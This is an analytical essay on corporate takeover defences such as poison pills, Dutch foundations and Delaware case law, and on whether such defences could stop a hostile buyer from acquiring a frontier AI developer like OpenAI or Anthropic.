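The Dutch telephone company KPN has had a protective foundation since 1994, when the state was selling its shares in the company. In August 2013 the Mexican group América Móvil, which already held almost 30 per cent of KPN, announced that it would offer €2.40 a share for the rest. Twenty days later the foundation exercised its option and received 4,258,098,272 preference shares, which gave it just under half of the votes.

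The foundation paid only €255 million for preferred shares carrying half the votes in a company worth about €10 billion, according to Blenkinsop (2013) in *Mexican telecoms invader comes up against Dutch fortress*. It paid about 6 cents a share.

The foundation, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013), accused América Móvil of deliberately choosing a hostile approach by preparing its bid without first trying to agree terms with KPN. It wanted the bidder to negotiate with KPN and the Dutch government over jobs, strategy, infrastructure and technology. América Móvil disputed this account, saying it had discussed the deal with KPN's management and board and with the government (domain-b, *America Movil withdraws €7.2-bn bid for Dutch telco Royal KPN*, 2013).

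The foundation said that judging the price was not its job, but the two companies were soon discussing the price. KPN wanted at least €3 a share, and Telecompaper's *America Movil abandons KPN takeover bid* (2013) reports that KPN would not keep talking without a higher offer. América Móvil withdrew in October. Fierce Wireless' *América Móvil withdraws bid for KPN* reports the company's explanation that the foundation had made it impossible to get more than 50 per cent. Both the price and the foundation were obstacles, and it is hard to say whether América Móvil would have paid €3 if the foundation had then stepped aside.

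In November the foundation asked KPN to cancel the preference shares, and with them its votes. KPN did so the following March (KPN, 2014). The Dutch market regulator's register shows that on the same day the foundation again held an option over a full set of new preference shares, which it could use in the same way against the next bidder (AFM, *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN*, 2014).

Even so, this defence had weak points that would matter to an AI developer. According to Blenkinsop, Dutch court rulings let a foundation hold its preference shares for no more than two years. He pointed out that América Móvil could buy more stock and wait for the foundation's votes to disappear, which would double América Móvil's share of the vote. Under KPN and Stichting Bescherming KPN's *Option Agreement Preference Shares B* (1994), either side could end the option on three months' notice if the foundation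 had not yet exercised it. A KPN board that liked a buyer could therefore have given notice, although the foundation would have had three months to react. Chazen and Werdmuller write that most companies cannot cancel these options on their own.

### Mylan and Teva

The drug company Mylan moved its legal home from Pennsylvania to the Netherlands in early 2015, and that April it gave a Dutch foundation an option to acquire its preferred shares. Teva, an Israeli rival, proposed to buy Mylan for about $40 billion. On 23 July the foundation exercised the option in full and received 488,388,431 preferred shares.

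Mylan was then trying to buy another drug company, Perrigo, which would have made Mylan harder for Teva to acquire. Mylan's shareholders had to approve that purchase, and Teva owned about 4.6 per cent of the ordinary shares. DCAT's *Mylan Uses Dutch Foundation to Thwart Teva’s Takeover Bid* (2015) quotes the foundation as wanting "a level playing field" in the vote. Drug Store News' *Dutch foundation exercises full call option on Mylan shares* (2015) reports that the foundation also opposed Teva because it believed the takeover would damage competition in generic drugs. The foundation had apparently considered how the buyer would affect people outside the company, and someone would have to consider the same about the buyer of an AI model.

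Four days later Teva dropped the bid. *Mylan's Successful Takeover Defense Against Teva's $40 Billion Hostile Bid* (2015), by Cravath, the law firm that represented Mylan, presents this as a win. But Teva announced at the same time that it would buy Allergan's generic drugs business instead. A purchase like that takes more than four days to arrange, so Teva must have been working on it before the foundation acted. The defence probably helped make Allergan look like the easier target.

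Mylan's shareholders never got to choose between selling to Teva and staying independent. Chazen and Werdmuller note that nobody had yet tested whether a foundation could block a bid that the board opposed but most ordinary shareholders wanted.

### Makino and Nidec

In Japan in December 2024, the electric motor maker Nidec announced without warning that it would bid ¥11,000 a share, or about ¥257 billion in all, for the machine tool company Makino. Makino asked for roughly another month to look at rival offers, and Nidec refused.

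Makino's board then adopted a rights plan, described in Law.asia's *Court ruling on Makino’s takeover defence against NIDEC*. If Nidec would not wait and Makino's shareholders approved the plan in June, every shareholder would receive rights to new shares, but only Nidec would be unable to use them. Nidec launched its offer anyway in April 2025 and asked the Tokyo District Court to halt the plan. The court refused on 7 May, and Nidec withdrew two days later, before the shareholders had voted. Bloomberg's *Makino Milling Shares Sink as Nidec Abandons Takeover Bid* (2025) reports that Makino's shares fell by as much as 21 per cent that day, the most on record.

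Makino had asked for a month and got well over a year. Tokuda (2026) discussed what happened in that time with Makino's president, Shotaro Miyazaki, in *Unsolicited takeover bid averted*. Makino first agreed to a takeover by MBK Partners, an Asian investment fund that had come forward as a white knight. Miyazaki said that MBK's plan was better for keeping the business going. In April 2026, the Japanese government recommended that MBK call off the purchase. According to Jiji Press' *Asian Fund MBK Cancels Makino Milling Machine Bid*, officials feared that a foreign owner might let Makino's high-performance machine tools, and information about them, go to military use. It was Japan's first such recommendation in 18 years, according to Chambers' *First-Ever FDI Suspension Recommendation Under Japan’s Post-2017 FEFTA Regime* (2026). MBK gave up eight days after the recommendation.

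A Japanese fund, NSSK, then proposed a bid of around ¥16,000 a share, about 45 per cent more than Nidec had offered. Makino ended talks with NSSK on 31 July 2026 and remained independent.

The pill drove Nidec away, and Makino's shareholders could later have had a much better price, though much else may have changed by then. But the pill did not protect Makino's technology from a buyer who might misuse it. The board preferred MBK because of its plans for the business, and the government had to stop the sale on security grounds. An AI developer's directors could make the same mistake by fighting off a bidder whose price they dislike, then selling to a friendlier but more dangerous one.

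### A better price from the same buyer

Half a dozen famous contests cannot give a success rate, because people remember the dramatic ones. Of these, Lotus and Twitter were sold to the bidders they had resisted, Lotus for slightly more than the original offer and Twitter for the same price. Circon held out for two years, then accepted a lower price from another buyer. KPN, Mylan and Makino stayed independent, but each time the bidder withdrew before it was clear whether the defence would hold against a majority of shareholders.

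A pill can benefit ordinary shareholders even if the company is sold. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a bidder opens at $60 but could afford $80. Without a pill, enough shareholders might accept $60 for the bidder to take control. A pill lets the board hold out until the bidder offers $75 and then redeem the rights, which leaves shareholders $15 a share better off. But if the company is an AI developer and the worry is what the bidder will do with the model, the higher price doesn't help, because the bidder still gets the weights.

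The higher premiums that Comment and Schwert found are good for shareholders, but they offer little reassurance to anyone worried about who the buyer is, because some were paid in takeovers that went through. Bargaining over price may even favour the wrong bidder. A company that plans to run a model on far more computers, or to spend less on safeguards, may expect to earn more from it and so can offer more.

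An eighteen-month delay helps mainly if somebody uses the time, for instance a government that needs a few months to investigate the buyer. The model that attracted the bidder might be out of date by the end of the delay, but whoever buys the company also gets the newer model.

The Dutch foundation comes closest to what a developer would need, because the people who decide do not gain from a higher price. But the KPN foundation meant its intervention to be short. In Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Policy of the Foundation*, its board explains that it should normally use its votes only for a limited period, because KPN's managers should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long. That rule is sensible for a telephone company, but a developer that must never sell to a particular buyer would need a holder whose votes do not expire after two years and who has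 instructions to refuse that buyer at any price.

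## When will courts let directors refuse an offer?

Courts usually let directors keep a pill in place if they think an offer is too low, but it is much less clear that directors can keep one because they think the buyer is dangerous. Delaware's judges have allowed pills since 1985, but they ask what the directors are trying to achieve. The reasons they have accepted nearly all concern shareholders' financial interests, and the directors of craigslist lost when they openly defended a pill on other grounds.

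### What directors have to prove

Household International adopted a rights plan in case it faced a coercive bid. In *Moran v. Household International, Inc* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the plan, and with it the basic legality of poison pills, in an opinion by McNeilly. But the court would look again when an actual bidder appeared and the directors had to decide whether to redeem the rights. Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman write in *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills* that the court left the limits on that decision largely undefined, and that lawyers argued about them for the next 25 years.

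The test comes from a 1985 case, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, about Mesa's two-stage bid for Unocal. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back 50 million shares from everyone except Mesa. The price was $72 a share, 57 per cent above the market price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight*. A lower court thought it illegal to leave one shareholder out, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed.

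Judges normally leave a board's decision alone if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had any rational business purpose. Moore would not go that far in a takeover, because directors who fight a bidder may be protecting their own jobs. They have to prove two things:

1. After a proper investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe that the bidder threatened the company.
2. Their defence was reasonable in relation to that threat. It must not force shareholders into a choice or make a takeover impossible, and it must fall within a range of reasonable responses.

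Directors who investigate a threat carefully still lose if the law does not recognise that threat (McCormick, 2021, *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*).

The *Unocal* ruling let directors consider a bid's effects on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community, which seemed to help a board worried about the public. But in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the same court added that directors may consider these groups only if doing so also brings some related benefit to shareholders.

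### Choosing between two buyers

Revlon's directors adopted a pill against a bid they thought was too low, and the court had no objection. Later, when the sale of the company had become inevitable, they favoured one buyer over another, partly to protect the company's debt holders. The court ruled that this was wrong because their job by then was to get shareholders the best price.

Suppose an AI developer organised as an ordinary Delaware corporation has decided to sell itself for cash. A careless buyer offers $100 a share and a careful one offers $90. The directors would find it very hard to justify taking the $90. They would have been much freer to reject both offers before they decided to sell, but a developer running out of money may have to sell.

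Directors can consider whether a buyer will be able to complete the purchase. If a government is likely to block the careless buyer, that buyer's $100 offer may be worth less than the careful buyer's $90 offer. Directors can therefore treat a safety concern as a financial one when regulators share it.

These rules might change. Thompson (2025), in *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court*, leaves open whether court decisions, legislation and company moves to other states since 2024 will disrupt the pattern set by the cases of the 1980s. A developer could also incorporate in another state, such as Nevada, which expressly lets directors consider the interests of the community and of society.

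### Holding out for a better price

Air Products, an industrial gas company, spent more than a year trying to buy its rival Airgas. According to JD Supra, it raised its cash offer from $60 to $70 a share and got three of its candidates elected to Airgas's board. The directors still unanimously considered the offer too low and kept the poison pill. Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* notes evidence that most shareholders were willing to sell, whether or not the price was adequate.

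In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let Airgas keep its pill. Potter Anderson's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* reports that the offer was fully financed and did not pressure anyone to sell, and that shareholders had had what the judge called "a full year" to hear the board's objections. It helped that most of the directors were independent and that three outside financial advisers also found the price inadequate. The judge did not seem entirely happy with the result. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Air Products & Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (2011), he said the Delaware Supreme Court's earlier rulings constrained his decision, and Hamilton (2011) reports that he declined to endorse a board that would "just say never".

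A developer's board that honestly thought a dangerous buyer's offer was too low could therefore refuse it for a long time without proving that the buyer was dangerous. This argument might often work, because nobody knows what a frontier developer will be worth in five years. But it fails once the buyer offers more than the board's own advisers think the company is worth.

The reason a board gives must also be its real one. McCormick writes that directors cannot justify a pill with beliefs they did not hold. In the case before her, the board's resolution and press release presented the pill partly as a takeover defence. She compared them with emails and testimony, and found that the directors had adopted it to discourage shareholder activism. If an AI developer's directors discussed bioweapons in their meetings but told a judge that they were worried about the price, they could expect the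 judge to reject that explanation too.

### A threat that nobody has made

McCormick's case concerned Williams, a pipeline company that handles about 30 per cent of America's natural gas. In early 2020, the pandemic and an oil price war cut its share price from $24 to about $11. Charles Cogut, a director and retired takeover lawyer, proposed a pill with a 5 per cent trigger. The plan also defined "acting in concert" so broadly that shareholders who coordinated informally might count as one holder. Cogut called pills "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance" and wanted this one to stop activist investors from pressing for changes for a year, although no activist had appeared.

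The directors said they feared activism in general, investors who wanted quick profits or might distract management, and someone rapidly buying up shares unnoticed. McCormick rejected the first two. Directors cannot treat shareholders' efforts to influence a company as a threat merely because the shareholders might choose badly. Nor can they rely on a fear of short-term investors when there are none. She assumed that the worry about rapid buying was legitimate, but found the pill too extreme a response. Williams's bankers had told the board that only 2 per cent of the pills they had identified had triggers below 10 per cent. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her decision that November (Valihura, 2021).

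A board can still adopt an ordinary pill before any bidder appears, as Household did. But a developer's board would be unwise to rely on a general fear of reckless buyers. It would need evidence about the actual bidder, such as how it had treated safeguards at other companies it had bought, or how much computing power it planned to give the model.

*Cheff v. Mathes* (1964), one of the older cases McCormick discusses, could be useful to an AI developer. An investor named Arnold Maremont was buying shares in Holland Furnace. He threatened to liquidate the company or change its sales force, and 25 key employees resigned. The court accepted that the directors could reasonably see him as a threat to the company's existence, and let the board buy him out. If a developer's best researchers began to leave because of a bidder, the directors could point to damage that was already happening, without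 having to persuade a judge that the bidder would misuse the model.

### craigslist

Craigslist ran its classified advertising website largely as a community service. Most advertisements were free, and its only revenue came from job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned most of the company. In 2004 the third shareholder, who had wanted craigslist to make more money, sold his 28.4 per cent to eBay.

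eBay paid $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. Its agreement with them allowed it to compete with craigslist, but if it did, it would lose several rights, including a veto over charter changes that hurt it. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares. eBay refused, and said it would welcome the chance to buy theirs.

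On 1 January 2008 they approved three measures without telling eBay:

- A rights plan, which would dilute eBay if it bought even another 0.01 per cent of the company, or any new investor who reached 15 per cent. eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer.
- A staggered board, which took away eBay's ability to elect a director on its own.
- An offer of one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave craigslist the right to buy first. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, and eBay's stake fell to 24.9 per cent.

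They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. They relied on a 1989 case in which Delaware's courts let Time's directors resist a bid from Paramount partly to protect the magazine publisher's journalistic culture.

William Chandler, who would decide the Airgas case five months later, cancelled the pill in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010). He thought that offering free advertisements to attract users was a sales tactic rather than a culture, and that the two men had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. The pill was also a poor fit for their stated aim, because they could protect the culture themselves for as long as they controlled the company, whoever owned eBay's shares.

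He also rejected the aim itself, though he did not have to. He admired the men's wish to serve their communities, but they had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had taken millions of dollars from an investor, so they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Directors of such a corporation could not use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximising shareholders' wealth.

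*The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010) describes the ruling as Delaware's first on a private company's pill, and its first on whether protecting a culture, apart from any effort to increase shareholder value, can justify one. The ruling is also the closest precedent against a pill based on safety, because an AI developer's directors would likewise be citing a reason other than money for stopping investors from selling to the highest bidder.

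Directors of a frontier AI company would have some better arguments than Newmark and Buckmaster. A particular bidder could pose an immediate danger, and a pill would help keep that bidder out. The directors might also show that customers pay for a model because they trust the company behind it. Chandler accepted that caring for other people can be good business, but the craigslist directors had made no serious attempt to prove that it was.

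A cash offer for every share makes that argument much harder to make. The shareholders will have been paid before the buyer does anything with the model, so any losses from later lawsuits or departing customers will fall on the buyer. The directors would have a stronger case if the bidder wanted only 60 per cent of the company, or was paying with its own shares, because the shareholders would then bear part of those losses.

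Chandler did leave the staggered board in place. eBay had agreed to give up its veto over charter changes if it competed, and Delaware law did not otherwise entitle it to a board seat. An AI developer's investors would similarly find it hard to complain about a restriction they had accepted when they bought their shares.

### Does a public benefit corporation have more freedom?

Craigslist was an ordinary corporation. Delaware began allowing public benefit corporations in 2013. Anthropic is now one, and so is OpenAI's business. The Delaware Code requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

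Much of Chandler's objection to the aim would not apply to a public benefit corporation, because he held craigslist's directors to the standards of the type of company they had chosen, and a public benefit corporation has different standards. If its charter names the safe development of AI as a purpose, the directors can argue that keeping a model from a reckless owner is part of their job. They would still need an honest motive, evidence about the bidder and a defence that addressed the danger.

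The Code also protects directors when they strike this balance. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is much easier to meet than the *Unocal* test. But a bidder would argue that directors who will lose their seats in a takeover are not disinterested, the same suspicion that led Moore to create the test. A judge might defer to the directors, or might apply *Unocal* and accept safety as a legitimate aim. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a pill at a public benefit corporation.

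No court appears to have decided how far *Revlon* applies to a public benefit corporation. The directors' balancing duty contains no exception for a sale of the company, so its wording would let them accept $90 from a careful buyer over $100 from a careless one. Accepting $40 would presumably be harder to defend.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a private company they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or about $10 billion of stock if the company is worth $500 billion. At a listed company they need only the lesser of 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, so going public makes such a lawsuit far easier to bring. A bidder might avoid the threshold by challenging the pill under *Unocal*, though that too is untested. The people a misused model might harm cannot sue under this duty, because under the Code directors do not owe it to them.

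The balancing duty gives directors room to refuse a dangerous buyer, but using it to force them to refuse would be difficult. A board that carefully considered the public interest and then accepted the highest offer could claim the same protection.

### A new board can cancel the pill

In the late 1990s some boards tried to stop their successors from cancelling a pill. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998) concerned a "dead hand" pill, which only the directors who had adopted it, or successors they approved, could redeem. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a shareholder's challenge, partly because Delaware law requires a company to put such differences between directors' powers in its charter.

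Later that year, Mentor Graphics made a hostile offer for Quickturn, a maker of chip-design equipment, and campaigned to replace its board. Quickturn's directors changed their pill so that a newly elected board could not redeem it for six months if doing so would help a bidder who had supported the board's election. The Delaware Supreme Court struck this down in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (Holland, 1998). It held that the delay would have kept the new directors from using their full power to manage the company, and that any limit on that power had to be in the charter. *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) describes both devices as ways to impede investors who wanted to elect directors committed to ending the pill.

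So a bidder who cannot defeat a pill in court can still start a proxy fight, a campaign to replace the board. How long this takes depends on the company. Williams's shareholders elected every director each year and could remove them between meetings. Airgas had a staggered board, so Air Products would have had to either win 67 per cent of the vote to remove all the directors at once or wait another eight months for the next election.

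The old directors cannot obstruct the election on the grounds that the bidder's candidates would be careless with the model. McCormick insists that directors may not decide that shareholders would vote mistakenly. A class veto in the charter avoids this problem because it would bind the new directors too.

A pill can occasionally restrain even someone who controls the votes. Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International, changed its bylaws to hinder the board and arranged to sell control to the Barclay brothers. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* reports that the Court of Chancery threw out the bylaw changes, which Black had made in bad faith, and upheld a pill against the sale. A founder who sold control of an AI developer openly and honestly would be much harder to stop.

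### Britain and Japan

British directors have less freedom to resist. Under the Takeover Code, once a bid has arrived or looks imminent, they cannot do anything that might frustrate it unless the shareholders approve. This rules out the usual American response of adopting a pill overnight, but does not cancel special share rights already in the company's articles.

Japan's Supreme Court also gives great weight to the shareholders' decision. In 2007 the American fund Steel Partners, which owned about 10 per cent of the condiment maker Bull-Dog Sauce, offered to buy the rest. Bull-Dog proposed the kind of plan that Makino later adopted against Nidec, with rights that the bidder could not use, but Steel Partners would receive cash of roughly the same value. Shareholders approved the plan with 83.4 per cent of the vote, and the court upheld it. The judges thought that shareholders should decide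 whether a bidder would harm their common interests, and that managers could not use such a plan just to keep control.

Two years earlier, the Tokyo High Court had said that a board might act alone against an abusive bidder, such as one who meant to strip the company of its intellectual property. That could describe someone who wanted an AI developer only for its weights. But the Supreme Court did not rely on this idea in the Bull-Dog case, and it would not obviously cover a buyer who kept the company intact and ran the model recklessly.

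## What stands in the way of a buyer at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals?

In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, had since started a rival developer, xAI, and was suing OpenAI over its plan to free its business from the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the bid four days later.

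Musk could not repeat what he had done at Twitter, where he began by buying shares on the market. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could accept an offer without the directors' consent or vote them out for refusing it. The directors owed their duties to a charitable purpose, not to investors who wanted the best price, so they could turn down a high offer without having to make the arguments that failed for craigslist's directors.

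The bid was still awkward for OpenAI, which was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A charity must receive a fair price for anything valuable it gives up. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, now had an outside offer to compare with whatever OpenAI proposed to pay. Ending the nonprofit's control would also have removed what had kept Musk out, because a company with ordinary voting shares can receive a hostile bid. According to press reports that month, OpenAI's directors were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit and a rights plan.

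The episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a buyer it liked, since the bidder was a competitor who was suing it. But the bid showed that a frontier developer can attract a hostile bidder with enough money to be taken seriously.

### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI dropped the idea of ending its nonprofit's control. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, and that a memorandum agreed with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director. It holds this power through its own class of stock, Class N.

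A bidder that bought every share the Foundation does not own would hold 74 per cent of the company but have no say in who its directors are. It could not force a merger either, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. If the directors favoured the bidder, the Foundation could replace them before they signed.

That protection depends on the Foundation being willing to act against a board that includes many of its own directors. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thinks that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation would also receive about a quarter of the price if the whole company were sold, and its directors could persuade themselves that the money would do a lot of good.

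OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation. Under the California memorandum it can order changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee probably could not use this power to refuse a buyer, because selling the company is not releasing a model. The committee might be more useful after a sale of the other 74 per cent, since a new majority owner who wanted to reduce the safeguards would still have to deal with it for as long as the Foundation kept its rights.

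Another of the agreed terms, which could matter more in a bid, requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. If choosing a buyer counts as such a question, they would have to ignore the higher price that an ordinary company's directors must accept under *Revlon*. A bidder would argue that a sale is a business decision, and no court has had to decide the issue.

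The nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not keep him out. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, had led to the dismissal.

If the Foundation refused a very generous bid, it would face many of the same people, and this time its decision would deprive employees and investors of the premium. Those investors include Microsoft, which has separate rights to use OpenAI's models.

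OpenAI may soon have public shareholders as well. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC but had not decided when to list. SEC rules require a company to publish such a draft at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The published version should make clear whether a change of control needs the Foundation's consent, or whether the Foundation could stop one only by changing the board. A listing would let a bidder build a stake without anyone's permission, but the stake would not win it a board seat while the Foundation picks all the directors.

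### Anthropic's five kinds of common stock

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and its defences are more elaborate than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it first filed that October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
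| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers whatever goes to shareholders as a whole, including the election of any director the trust does not choose. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and shareholders elect the other three.

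The number of votes attached to the Class F share adjusts so that it keeps 50.1 per cent of the total. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 15.06 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that this lets each co-founder keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98 per cent of their shares. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent, so with ordinary shares they would eventually have lost much of their voting power.

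Class N shares give Anthropic's largest business partners no vote. Google bought about $10 billion more of the company's stock around the time of the listing (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Both companies have enormous data centres, so as buyers they could scale up a model quickly. But Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a bidder who bought Google's stake would get votes that Google never had.

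### A bidder who buys every Class A share

Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it filed its prospectus, so very few buyers could afford even a large part of it. Suppose one of them bought every Class A share, including those of the co-founders, who somehow kept their seats in the company that holds Class F.

With 49.9 per cent of the general vote, the bidder would lose each of the three general seats to the co-founders' candidate, who would get 50.1 per cent. It would have no vote on the trust's four directors. It would have spent perhaps a trillion dollars to own most of Anthropic's profits, and would have no allies on the board. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

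Trying to merge with Anthropic would not help the bidder, because the board and then the shareholders would have to approve the merger agreement. The trust chooses most of the board, and the co-founders can outvote all the other shareholders.

Under this structure, a bidder cannot buy control on the market, whereas a rights plan makes control expensive. The structure resembles the KPN foundation's defence, except that Anthropic's co-founders have slightly more than half of the votes, rather than slightly less, and no deadline for giving them up.

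The same voting arithmetic that keeps public shareholders from selling Anthropic to a dangerous buyer would help a buyer the co-founders like. If the board approved a merger, the Class F share alone could supply the majority that Delaware law requires, even if every public shareholder voted against it. Class A would have a separate vote on the merger only if Anthropic's charter provided one, because Delaware law does not. Public shareholders therefore probably cannot stop the people in charge from selling to a dangerous buyer.

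### If the co-founders disagree, or leave

Seven people control the Class F share, and they might not agree about a bid. According to Lichtenberg, if no majority agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the rule similarly.

A bidder with most of the Class A votes can therefore win the general vote without the support of four co-founders, as long as four don't agree to oppose it. Suppose it has 60 per cent of the Class A votes, and three co-founders support it, three oppose it and one is undecided. Because no four co-founders agree, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the bidder has 60 per cent of the entire general vote.

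Even then, the bidder would win only the three general seats and any shareholder vote on a merger. It would still need a board majority to approve the merger, and the trust would choose four of the seven directors.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of its original seven members for 90 days, which means at least five would have to leave. All seven were still members when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so this could easily take decades, though it could happen quickly if they fell out. Once the share was gone, whoever owned most of the Class A shares would control the general vote.

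Anthropic has prepared for that moment with a staggered board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. While the trust fills four seats, this adds fairly little protection, since a bidder who won all three general seats would still be in the minority. It would matter much more if the trust had lost its power too, because the bidder would then face the same two-election delay that held up US Surgical at Circon.

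The prospectus provides for the Class T share passing to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would give them legal grounds to refuse a reckless plan, but the new holder could replace them with people who interpret those provisions more loosely.

### What the trust could do about a buyer

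The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most like a Dutch protective foundation. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, it is a "purpose trust", meaning that the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Its purpose, which Anthropic shares, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

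The prospectus gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI, and the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. So the trustees cannot vote against a merger themselves and have to work through the directors they appoint.

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the trustees must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which describes the charter as it stood in 2024, puts the notice at five calendar days before Anthropic sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), is based on the charter as amended in September 2026 and gives two examples of actions that require notice, the transfer of a majority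 of the shares and Anthropic's transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The second is unusual because most takeover defences don't cover what happens to a company's assets. All three accounts predate the listing, for which Anthropic planned further charter changes, so the current wording may differ.

The right to hear about a transfer is much weaker than the right to refuse it. Suppose Anthropic's management tells the trustees on a Monday that it will transfer a model to another company on Saturday. The trustees have to find out who the recipient is and what it wants, then decide whether to object. If they object and the board will not listen, they have to remove some or all of their four directors, find replacements willing to start at once, and get the new board to cancel the deal before Saturday. They could do it, but they all have other jobs. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global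 health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank.

If the trustees had a consent right, the transfer would have to wait until they agreed to it. With notice alone, it goes ahead unless they act in time, so a trust too divided, distracted or short of members to act would fail to stop a deal that a consent right would have blocked.

Notice helps even less when shareholders are selling. The board has to approve a transfer of a model, or can at least forbid it, but it has no general power to stop a pension fund from selling its Class A shares to a bidder. The trustees might learn that a majority of the shares was about to change hands, and then find that their directors could do nothing about it without a rights plan or something similar.

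Vacancies also weaken the trust's power. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a three-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote on a sale that they were meant to be able to win. The trustees could fix this at any time by filling the fourth seat.

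It is hard to predict how closely the trustees would examine a buyer. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". By late October 2026 the four serving trustees were Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That might be enough for some bids. Fontaine and Stubbs, who advises the American government on national security, would probably see the problem with a buyer linked to a hostile state. But none of the four has made a career of studying the questions that would arise if a respectable company wanted to train the next model on ten times as many computers.

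### Who can overrule the trust?

A bidder who could not win over the trustees might try to remove them, and accounts differ considerably on how hard that would be.

Anthropic said in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of the stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it gave no figures. It described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

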